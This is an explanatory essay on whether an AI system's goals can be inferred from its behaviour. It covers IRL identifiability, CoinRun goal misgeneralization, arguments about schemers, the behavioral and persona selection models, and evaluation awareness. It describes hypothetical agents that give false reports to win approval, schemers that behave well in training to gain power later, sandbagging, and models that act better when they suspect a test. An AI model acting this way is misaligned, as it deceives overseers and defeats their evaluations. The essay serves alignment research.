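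The last step is also less secure for some machines than for people. The shortest program for a chess computer's moves may well consist of a search procedure and a score for winning. In that case, the sensible pair of planner and reward is about as simple as any other, and the degenerate pairs may be slightly longer because they add lines to the same program. We can't assume this of a trained neural network, since nobody wrote its planner and reward as separate parts.

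Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Penalizing only complex rewards favors the explanation that the agent has no goal, and penalizing only complex planners favors the explanation that it wants exactly what it does. Counting computing time looks more promising, because under the second explanation a planner that compares every action has to run the policy once per action. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner able to read the reward's source code could detect that the reward is defined by the policy, and run the policy only once.

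### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, isolates the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay hosted by Arbital. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this version of the problem far from solved.

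Christiano's reason is that a more accurate model of behavior only leads to better imitation. A machine meant to outperform a human expert has to identify which parts of the expert's behavior to discard, so he calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". People are not rational agents with some noise added, and he doubts that describing how they depart from rationality is any easier than describing their behavior completely. Simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he does not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

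People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about goals and rationality, which they call normative assumptions, that were not learned from observing behavior. For the coding agent, we might assume that it usually does better than chance at getting what it wants, which excludes the reversed planner. If we also assume that it has some goal, we exclude the planner that ignores its reward. A reward for doing exactly what the agent does is consistent with both assumptions. To exclude it, we would need to restrict the form of the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of honesty and approval.

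Language models offer a possible shortcut, because human writing is full of judgments about motives. If told that a chess master lost to a small child, a language model can suggest that the master let the child win. This method selects one explanation by using normative assumptions from text, so it is consistent with the theorem. It is also more convincing for people than for AI systems. Text about why people write accurate reports is weak evidence about why a trained model does, since the model may have acquired the habit in a different way.

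Evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions can also help us choose between explanations that fit its behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker against a confident Bob. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose it to Bob to flatter him. She calls his bet. This makes sense if she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, but it makes equal sense if she wants to lose and judges from Bob's confidence that she probably will. If her decision procedure estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it exceeded one half, that would support the first explanation. If it estimated her chance from Bob's behavior and called when it was below one half, that would support the second. But this works only if the quantity labeled as her chance of winning really represents that.

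### When the behavioral model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers usually assume a standard behavioral model for the planner and hope it is close enough to the truth. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in that model are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β, provided it is positive, because this only changes the units of the inferred reward. If we need only the best actions and not the full ranking, the agent may make mistakes in any pattern, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. For instance, an agent that gives a false report in 1% of runs regardless of the stakes would still appear to prefer the truth. If we instead assume that the agent is perfectly optimal, no error of any kind is harmless.

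In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of an error using a distance between rewards called STARC. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, while unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, no environment where actions matter allows a guarantee better than 0.5.

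A small error about an agent's discount rate can lead to an inferred reward that favors the wrong action. Suppose the coding agent can report a failure at once for 1 point, or investigate first for 0 points and then write a better report for 2. With a discount rate of 0.9, investigating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so the agent usually investigates. An observer who believes the rate is 0.91 might infer a reward of −900 for investigating and 991 for the report that follows. This fits the agent's behavior because −900 + 0.91 × 991 is also about 1.8. But at the agent's actual rate, the inferred reward makes investigating worth −900 + 0.9 × 991 = −8.1 points, and the best choice would be to report at once.

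Errors about the environment have similar effects. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Giving 1 point for each outcome yields the same average reward as giving −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. If we wrongly believe that the agent always moves straight, these rewards seem to describe opposite goals, and we can't determine from the behavior which is right. The agent's own false beliefs about the environment cause the same problem, because the agent then plans for a different environment from the one the investigator has in mind.

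Small errors in the observed policy can also lead us to infer the wrong goal. With β = 5, an agent that gains 0.01 points for a truthful report gives one 51.2% of the time, and an agent that loses 0.01 points gives one 48.8% of the time. These agents have opposite goals, but a small error in the measured rates could make us mistake one for the other. A small error would not cause this mistake for the coding agent, which gives a truthful report 99.3% of the time.

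These are worst cases, so their plausibility matters. The discount example needs rewards in the hundreds that nearly cancel. If no reward could exceed 10 points in size, the same error in the discount rate would shift the value of investigating by at most 0.1 points, and we would still infer the agent's preference correctly. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in a similar way, but warn that the true reward has to remain among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Making the model of the planner more accurate therefore seems worthwhile, even though no imperfect model comes with a general guarantee.

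### Could not or did not try

The distinction between planner and reward also matters in practice when testing AI models. If a model fails a task because it lacks the ability, the failure is evidence about the planner. If it has the ability but doesn't use it, the failure may be evidence about the goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring ability on small tasks and then checking whether models used it in larger ones. They define goal-directedness as

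(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model used all the relevant ability it has, even if it did the task badly. In one task, the model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors there to simulate the tower it would have built if it had measured as carefully as it could. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

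They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not nearly to the predicted level. The length of the text the model had to process did not explain the shortfall.

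The study shows that these models did not fully use an ability they had, provided they understood how the small tasks fit into the large one, but it does not show why. Everitt and colleagues measure pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model with the goals of building a tall tower and taking few steps could rationally stop after one measurement. Its low score would then reflect the second goal rather than weak pursuit of the first, and the measurements fit both explanations. The models are also old by now, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses.

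A more recent study tests ability by asking models to judge finished answers. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians specify what a good reply to a simulated user in a mental health crisis should contain. "Omission and inability yield identical output", they write, so when a model's reply failed a criterion, they showed the model that reply next to one that met the criterion and asked which was the better message to send. In a second condition, they disclosed the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. The results cover 22 models and 3,922 failed criteria, weighted by importance. In 85.0% of cases, the models did not prefer the compliant reply but could identify it when shown the criterion. In 4.1%, they could not identify it even then.

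An inability to recognize a good reply therefore explains little of the failure. But recognizing a good reply is easier than writing one, and Rein and colleagues do not claim to know why the original replies left things out. The preference also depended partly on the particular replies used. When the researchers used a compliant reply written by another model, the models favored the alternative in 34.0% of their choices, up from 10.4%.

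Some failures are bad luck. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) notes that public records of coding agents usually contain one attempt per model at each problem, which is not enough to distinguish an unlucky run from a hard problem or a weak model. Repeated attempts help identify bad luck. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually took at least 30 samples per question and divided each model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Errors that vary at random are poor evidence that a model is steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Consistent errors are not good evidence of this either, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the same way every time.

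A score alone can occasionally show that a failure was not due to inability. Neuropsychologists who suspect a patient of faking use questions with two possible answers. Someone who knows none of the answers should get about half right, and would get 30 or fewer out of 100 only about once in 25,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favor answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so a score near chance does not show that a model was trying.

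## Does knowing how a system was trained tell us its goal?

Developers choose a system's training tasks and reward, so their knowledge of its training could supply the prior that the behavioral record lacks. This assumes that a system tends to learn the goal its developers had in mind. Under that assumption, if the coding agent's developers rewarded truthful reports, honesty may seem a more likely goal than stranger ones that fit the record, such as *h* = −2 and *a* = 3. But experiments with small video games show that a system may not learn the intended goal.

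### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorizing a route.

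The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without aiming for it. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the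 end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Even a complete record of the training would not have revealed the agent's goal, because reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all earned the full reward. Langosco and colleagues needed a further test to separate the last two. They made the wall permeable, and the agent kept moving right, straight through the wall, all 114 times it got there. The same training had produced a different substitute for the coin in another part of the system. The critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

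When several goals would work equally well in training, the biases of the network and the training method partly determine which one a system learns. In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in the training favored color over shape, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

A training history is more useful for showing which goals the training has failed to separate, and therefore what to change. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became far more likely to pursue it in the test. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 41% of those levels, so it would lose reward in less than 1% of all its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an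 agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. The coding agent's developers could similarly include a few training runs in which the reviewer wants false reports, and still reward true ones.

### Counting the goals that would pass

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers an ambiguity that would be harder to remove. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It has to know that it is in training and want something beyond the current task. For instance, the coding agent might want to fill the world with paperclips. If it expected its developers to retrain an agent they caught lying, it would report failed tests truthfully until it no longer had to worry about being retrained. The solution set includes a great many such goals, along with honesty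 and approval.

In Carlsmith's counting argument, a non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can do so with any of a huge range of long-term goals. On the strict version, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, on which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until we have some reason to think that training avoids it. Similarly, suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. He may prefer Mexican food, so we can't tell from the numbers alone, but they still seem somewhat relevant.

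Carlsmith's gut estimate is about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level would be a schemer if developers trained it with 2023 methods on long real-world tasks. Several considerations keep the estimate from being higher. A schemer has to work out why it should behave well and keep checking whether it can safely stop, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalizes long-term goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward. And behaving well may not protect the schemer's goal, since training continues to adjust the model.

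Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. They give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A rule that fits the 992 problems can give any answer to the others, so a rule picked at random from those that fit would get only about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. But trained networks do learn to solve new addition problems. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training doesn't produce such networks.

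The number of goals gives no probability until we add a measure, a rule for how much weight each goal gets. Counting every goal once amounts to a uniform prior, so the result depends on what we count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising spontaneously.

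Several people answered them in the comments on the essay. One answer is to count a network's possible parameter settings instead of rules. Simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated rules do, so this count correctly favors networks that generalize. It might also favor schemers, if an arbitrary long-term goal is simpler to specify than the intended one. But nobody understands large networks well enough to carry out the count.

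Other commenters object that if some goals carry far more weight than others, the weights determine the answer and the number of goals doesn't matter. The CoinRun results seem to support this objection. A huge number of strange goals would fit a training set with 2% of its coins in random places, yet the agents mostly learned to pursue the coin.

Defenders of counting respond that a CoinRun agent cannot scheme. It does not know that it is in training, so it does well only if its goal is close to the rewarded one. A model that does know could do well with almost any long-term goal. This is a good reason not to rely on CoinRun or addition as evidence about much more capable systems. The argument keeps the schemer's goals in the solution set, but it doesn't establish how probable they are. The 25% and 0.1% estimates both depend on judgments about what training favors.

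### What training selects for

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (December 2025) try to work out a system's goal from the causes and effects of reward. They treat a trained model as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions the model expects to bring about a certain result. To predict whether training will strengthen a motivation, they ask whether acting on it would earn reward and so help it keep its influence once the model is in use.

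Suppose the coding agent's reward in training is the reviewer's approval, but in 5% of runs the reviewer can't check the tests and approves only if the agent reports good news. An honest agent wins approval in 95% of runs and an approval-seeking agent wins it in all of them, so training favors the approval-seeking agent. Mallen and Shlegeris make the general point that when the reward is flawed, the motivation developers intended doesn't earn the most reward.

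They distinguish three categories of motivation that could earn the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence over the model's later behavior.
- Schemers want something that such influence would help them to get.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together earn full reward, such as passing the tests in coding tasks and pleasing a scoring program in conversations.

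Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can all behave identically in training. Afterward, a fitness-seeker will probably keep following local incentives, while a schemer will try to gain lasting power. A kludge's behavior will depend on the motivations it combines.

Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors to choose among the categories, but the priors conflict. The counting prior favors schemers over fitness-seekers. The speed prior favors fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers don't have to reason about how reward will serve some distant goal, and it may favor kludges of quick habits over both. A schemer that never has to do anything except earn reward may eventually be motivated only by reward. The intended motivation may also have an advantage if the training material makes it especially prominent. Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect a real model to have perfectly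 selected motivations, partly because it may never try some of the actions that would earn the most reward.

Developers also test their models and retrain those that fail, which adds another kind of selection. For example, they might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model motivated by reward will accept and reveal that motivation, but one seeking influence after training will refuse, because it expects developers to remove any tendency to accept. Testing can therefore eliminate some unintended motivations while favoring schemers that are good enough to pass.

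The behavioral selection model leaves out some possible influences on motivation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, identifies the most important omission as the effect of an AI system reflecting on what it wants. The order of events in training may also matter. If early penalties steer a system away from one kind of cheating, it may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

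### A character from pretraining

A language model learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, before anyone rewards it for its answers. Predicting what a person will write, or what a character in a story will do, requires some model of their beliefs and aims. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an AI assistant, mostly selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. If they are right, we should predict how the system will act in a new situation by asking what the Assistant would do.

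Marks and colleagues describe this process as updating a probability distribution over characters. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have responded that way and lowers that of the others. If the coding agent starts out equally likely to be an honest engineer or a people-pleaser, training on reports of failed tests to a vigilant reviewer leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because both characters would make those reports. But the training might also include conversations in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user. If the honest engineer would do this 90% of the time and the people-pleaser 60%, each conversation multiplies the odds in favor of the honest engineer by 1.5, and ten of them raise the odds to about 58 to 1.

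So the training history can provide information about the coding agent's goal that its coding record doesn't. This inference works only if honesty in conversation and honesty about code go together in the trained model, as they often do in people.

The strongest support for this idea comes from cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior well beyond that task. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. These results fit the idea because a character who inserts vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most to be malicious,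 and one who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century.

The characters available to a model also seem to include fictional AI systems. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training encouraged this goal, which is familiar from stories about AI takeover. An AI system's statement about its own goal can therefore reflect text in its training data rather than what its training rewarded.

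### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts are partly compatible. Mallen and Shlegeris include pretraining among their priors, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behavior the Assistant explains. But the two accounts lead to different expectations about the same training.

If post-training selects a character, the effect of a training example depends on what it implies about someone who would act that way. Two 2025 studies cited by Marks and colleagues support this. Training on insecure code made the model broadly malicious, but training on the same code did not when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. Selection for behavior alone gives no reason to expect this difference, because the model produces the same code in both cases. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems in the pretraining text made the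 assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better, although the model earns no reward for reading them.

Under behavioral selection, by contrast, we would expect motivations that follow the flaws of the reward, including some that no human-like character would have. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model in an Anthropic experiment that sought to cheat for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation, which is how a kludge would behave. If the coding agent were similar, we could learn nothing from the ten honest conversations about how it reports failed tests. Marks and colleagues can accommodate such a case because they allow the Assistant to vary with context, but this makes their account harder to test. *From personas to intentions* raises the related objection that most existing methods for studying personas are used to describe behavior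 in familiar situations, not to find evidence that could separate competing explanations of a model's motives.

Marks and colleagues also consider goals that belong to no character. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters had that goal. One of their experiments shows that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to assign the model either a probability problem or a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model completed the message, the coin selected the probability problem 88% of the time and the poisoning program 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the pretrained version typically treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The experiment does not show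 whether the preference spread from the Assistant to the rest of the model's predictions or belongs to the model as a whole.

The importance of pretraining may also change as developers do more reinforcement learning. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the habits a model learns by imitating text to matter less as training optimizes its behavior harder. Marks and colleagues think their account could also become less useful, but their impression is that it predicted behavior no worse in 2025 than before, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

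## Can more behavioral tests narrow the set of goals?

A well-chosen test can rule out goals that no amount of ordinary observation could. Langosco and colleagues made the wall in CoinRun permeable and found that their agent was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

The same is true of the coding agent. Its record provides two measurements, *h* + *a* and *c*, of three unknown weights. Suppose an investigator now gives the agent a reviewer who would prefer a false report. The truthful report earns *h* points and the false one *a*, so the frequency of truthful reports measures *h* − *a*. This adds a third row to the matrix of measurements:

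*G* = [1 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 −1 0]

The rank rises from 2 to 3, and the record now determines all three weights. A thousand more runs with the original reviewer would instead have added only copies of the first row, leaving the rank at 2.

The new test also needs far fewer runs. When the second reviewer differed from the first only by approving 90% of truthful reports, the investigator needed roughly 100,000 runs with each reviewer to measure honesty with a standard error of 0.1 points. If the true weights are *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3, and β = 5, about 600 runs with the original reviewer and 40 with the reviewer who wants a false report give a slightly smaller standard error. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so solving for the weights does not magnify the errors.

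### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh asked how much an investigator could learn about an optimal agent by choosing which environments to watch it in. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the units of reward and from the constant reward function, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity remains when the investigator has not yet watched the agent in a situation where two candidate goals lead to different actions.

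For example, an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that lies on the way. An investigator can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away, it must value *y*, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

If the investigator can impose any transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the state, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The investigator first runs a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner, to see which it prefers. One experiment can test every pair at once, so with 1,000 states, ten experiments find the most valuable state and ten more find the least valuable. The agent then chooses between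 staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Each experiment tests all the states together, and the investigator adjusts the odds of the gamble each time to halve the range of possible values for each state. Seven more experiments place every state on the scale from worst to best with an error of less than 1%.

We can use the same kind of search on the coding agent. Suppose the agent is optimal, with *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.7, and the reviewer never approves truthful reports but approves false ones with a probability *q* that the investigator can set. A truthful report earns 0.3 points and a false one earns 0.7*q* on average, so the agent starts to lie once *q* passes 3/7, or about 43%. By finding that threshold, the investigator learns the ratio of *h* to *a*. If honesty had the larger weight, the agent would be truthful at every *q*, and the investigator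 would have to offer more than one approval for a lie to find the ratio.

Most investigators have a limited choice of environments and can run only a few experiments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of remaining rewards, whatever the agent does. The rule works well because an observation never rules out more goals after other experiments than it would have before them. It needs at most *n* ln(*V*/ε) experiments to come within ε of the best result any method can guarantee with *n* experiments, where *V* is an upper limit on the initial volume.

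They tried this on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five squares were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. When they used only one maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings had an average worst error of more than 5 points.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the analysis to a machine that learns a person's preferences over a series of tasks. The mathematics also applies to an investigator studying an AI system. In the paper's model, the reward has an unknown part that stays the same in every task and a known part that belongs to the task, such as a bonus for parking a car. A learner that can choose the tasks needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find the unknown part to within ε in each state, however many states there are.

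The guarantee is weaker when the learner doesn't choose the tasks, as when a team watches an agent do its normal work. The learner must predict the best behavior in each task, and it sees a demonstration only when its prediction falls short by more than ε. With *d* unknown weights, it makes at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε) such mistakes, and no method can guarantee fewer than the order of *d* log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, the paper's formula allows at most 48 mistakes with two weights and about 121,000 with 100. The bound doesn't limit how long the learner may wait for an informative task. If the same task keeps coming, the learner soon stops making mistakes but may never identify the goal.

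Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can change the incentives but not the environment. The coding agent shows why this may fail. Suppose the investigator keeps the original reviewer and increases the point penalty for truthful reports until the agent starts to lie. The penalty then equals *h* + *a*, which the investigator already knew. The investigator can't learn anything about *h* − *a* from any set of incentives, because with this reviewer every available action provides honesty and approval in equal amounts.

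### Two discount rates or two environments

Differences in patience can also help separate an agent's motives. Suppose the reviewer's approval arrives one step after the report. The truthful report is then worth *h* + γ*a*, so a less patient agent gives less weight to approval but still gives full weight to honesty. If we could observe two agents with the same *h* and *a* but discount rates γ of 0.9 and 0.5, we could measure *h* + 0.9*a* and *h* + 0.5*a* and solve for both weights.

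Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for the maximum causal entropy model, which they call entropy regularization. Under their recipe for fitting rewards, one policy leaves the value function *v* free, with one unknown number for each state. Now take two agents that have the same reward but different discount rates or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two expressions must be equal:

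(1/β) log π₁(*a*|*s*) + *v*₁(*s*) − γ₁E₁[*v*₁(S′)] = (1/β) log π₂(*a*|*s*) + *v*₂(*s*) − γ₂E₂[*v*₂(S′)]

This gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, or |*S*||*A*| equations for the 2|*S*| unknown values of *v*₁ and *v*₂. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two agents "differ enough." The coefficients of the unknowns form a matrix, and the two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|*S*| − 1. The rank can't be 2|*S*|, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the behavior. For three agents, the required rank is 3|*S*| − 1.

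The software project with two states has four equations and four unknowns, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5 give the required rank of 3. Potential shaping produced two rewards for this project, one for keeping the tests passing and one for repairing them, that no behavior at a discount rate of 0.9 could distinguish. At that rate, with β = 5, an agent with either reward repairs a failing project 98.9% of the time. At a discount rate of 0.5, an agent with the first reward repairs it 92.4% of the time, and an agent with the second practically always does.

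Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on a simulated 100-square grid, where the agent sometimes slips to a random neighboring square. It held for two agents that slipped at different rates, and for two that slipped at the same rate but had different discount rates. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a usable answer when the observed policies contain errors, as with the two nearly identical reviewers. Rolland and colleagues add that errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank misleading, and they give a safety margin for these errors.

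These results are easier to apply by changing the environment than by changing the discount rate. Nobody can directly set a trained model's discount rate, and a second model trained to be less patient might also have a different goal. The results also assume that reward depends only on the state and action, so the coding agent's state must record whether the reviewer approved. Otherwise the approval goal would seem to change whenever the reviewer changed.

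### What no environment reveals

Some parts of a goal remain hidden no matter how many agents and environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes but which neither the agent's actions nor anything else in the environment influences. If we add 5 points to an agent's reward on every rainy day, its behavior stays the same, because the agent can't affect whether it rains.

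This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the variable. Suppose the coding agent wants its company's share price to rise. If nothing it can do in any of the tests affects the price, its behavior will not reveal this motive. The motive could start to matter when someone gives the agent control of the company's announcements.

An investigator may still predict behavior without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that observations in two environments are enough to predict the best policy in a third exactly when watching an agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid while being pushed by wind that its actions could not affect. Observing four agents, each under a different wind pattern, was enough to predict optimal behavior under any other pattern. The reward remained ambiguous, and observing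 more agents provided no further information.

Assuming a short list of possible motives also helps. In a standard economic model of a firm's investment decisions, observations from two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant required a rank of 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's output, its existing capital and its new investment), the same observations determined it exactly. This depends on having the right list, which is much harder to find for an AI system than for a firm in a model.

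### When the agent suspects a test

So far, we have assumed that the agent responds to a test as it would respond to the same situation in real use. Suppose that the coding agent wants approval from whoever really reads its report, and that it suspects the reviewer who wants a false report is an invention of its developers. The developers would approve of the truth. If the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that it is in a test, the truthful report earns *h* + *pa* on average and the false one (1 − *p*)*a*. The difference between them is

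*h* + (2*p* − 1)*a*

If *p* = 0, the test measures *h* − *a*, as the investigator intended. If *p* = 1, it measures *h* + *a* again, and the new row of the matrix is another copy of the first. An investigator who overlooks this will still calculate definite weights. The table shows what happens with an agent that cares only about approval (*h* = 0, *a* = 1) when β = 5 and the investigator assumes that *p* = 0:

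| Agent's probability that it is in a test | What the test measures | Truthful reports in the test | Weights the investigator infers (*h*, *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *h* − *a* | 0.7% | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | *h* | 50% | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.9 | *h* + 0.8*a* | 98.2% | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 1 | *h* + *a* | 99.3% | (1, 0) |

The agent appears more honest when it is more certain that it is in a test, so an investigator can overestimate its honesty. More runs would not reveal this mistake, because each run repeats the same measurement. The investigator would have to know how certain the agent is that it is in a test, or vary that certainty.

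### Normative indistinguishability

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies this problem in general terms. A model shows evaluation awareness if its behavior depends on any signal correlated with being evaluated, such as the wording of a prompt or the formatting of a task. The model does not have to recognize that it is being tested. It may have learned a habit that happens to depend on the formatting, or it may pursue different aims when it appears to be under evaluation, and the two can produce identical test results.

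An evaluation covers a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. A hypothesis about the model specifies how it would behave in every possible history, given the signals it receives. The indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses that would produce the same distribution of test results as the true one. This is the solution set when the record consists of tests. Normative indistinguishability means that the model is aligned under some hypotheses in this set and not under others. An aligned model keeps to the intended norms outside the tests as well as in them.

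Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behavior only in a finite set of histories.
- The hypotheses include some under which behavior depends on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested histories and disagree on some others.

So no behavioral test within that evaluation can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a tested history is the product of the evaluator's probabilities for each input and the model's probabilities for each response, averaged over the possible signals. The evaluator's probabilities do not depend on the hypothesis, and the model's are assumed to be the same under both. Each possible set of test results therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses.

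Much of this result follows from assuming a rich enough space of hypotheses. The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and the proof would work just as well for a model that ignored all signs of testing, since any finite set of tests leaves some situations untried. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative, not a universal impossibility result, and notes that severely restricting the hypothesis space could make identification possible again. As with Carlsmith's schemers, showing that a troublesome hypothesis fits the evidence does not show that it is probable.

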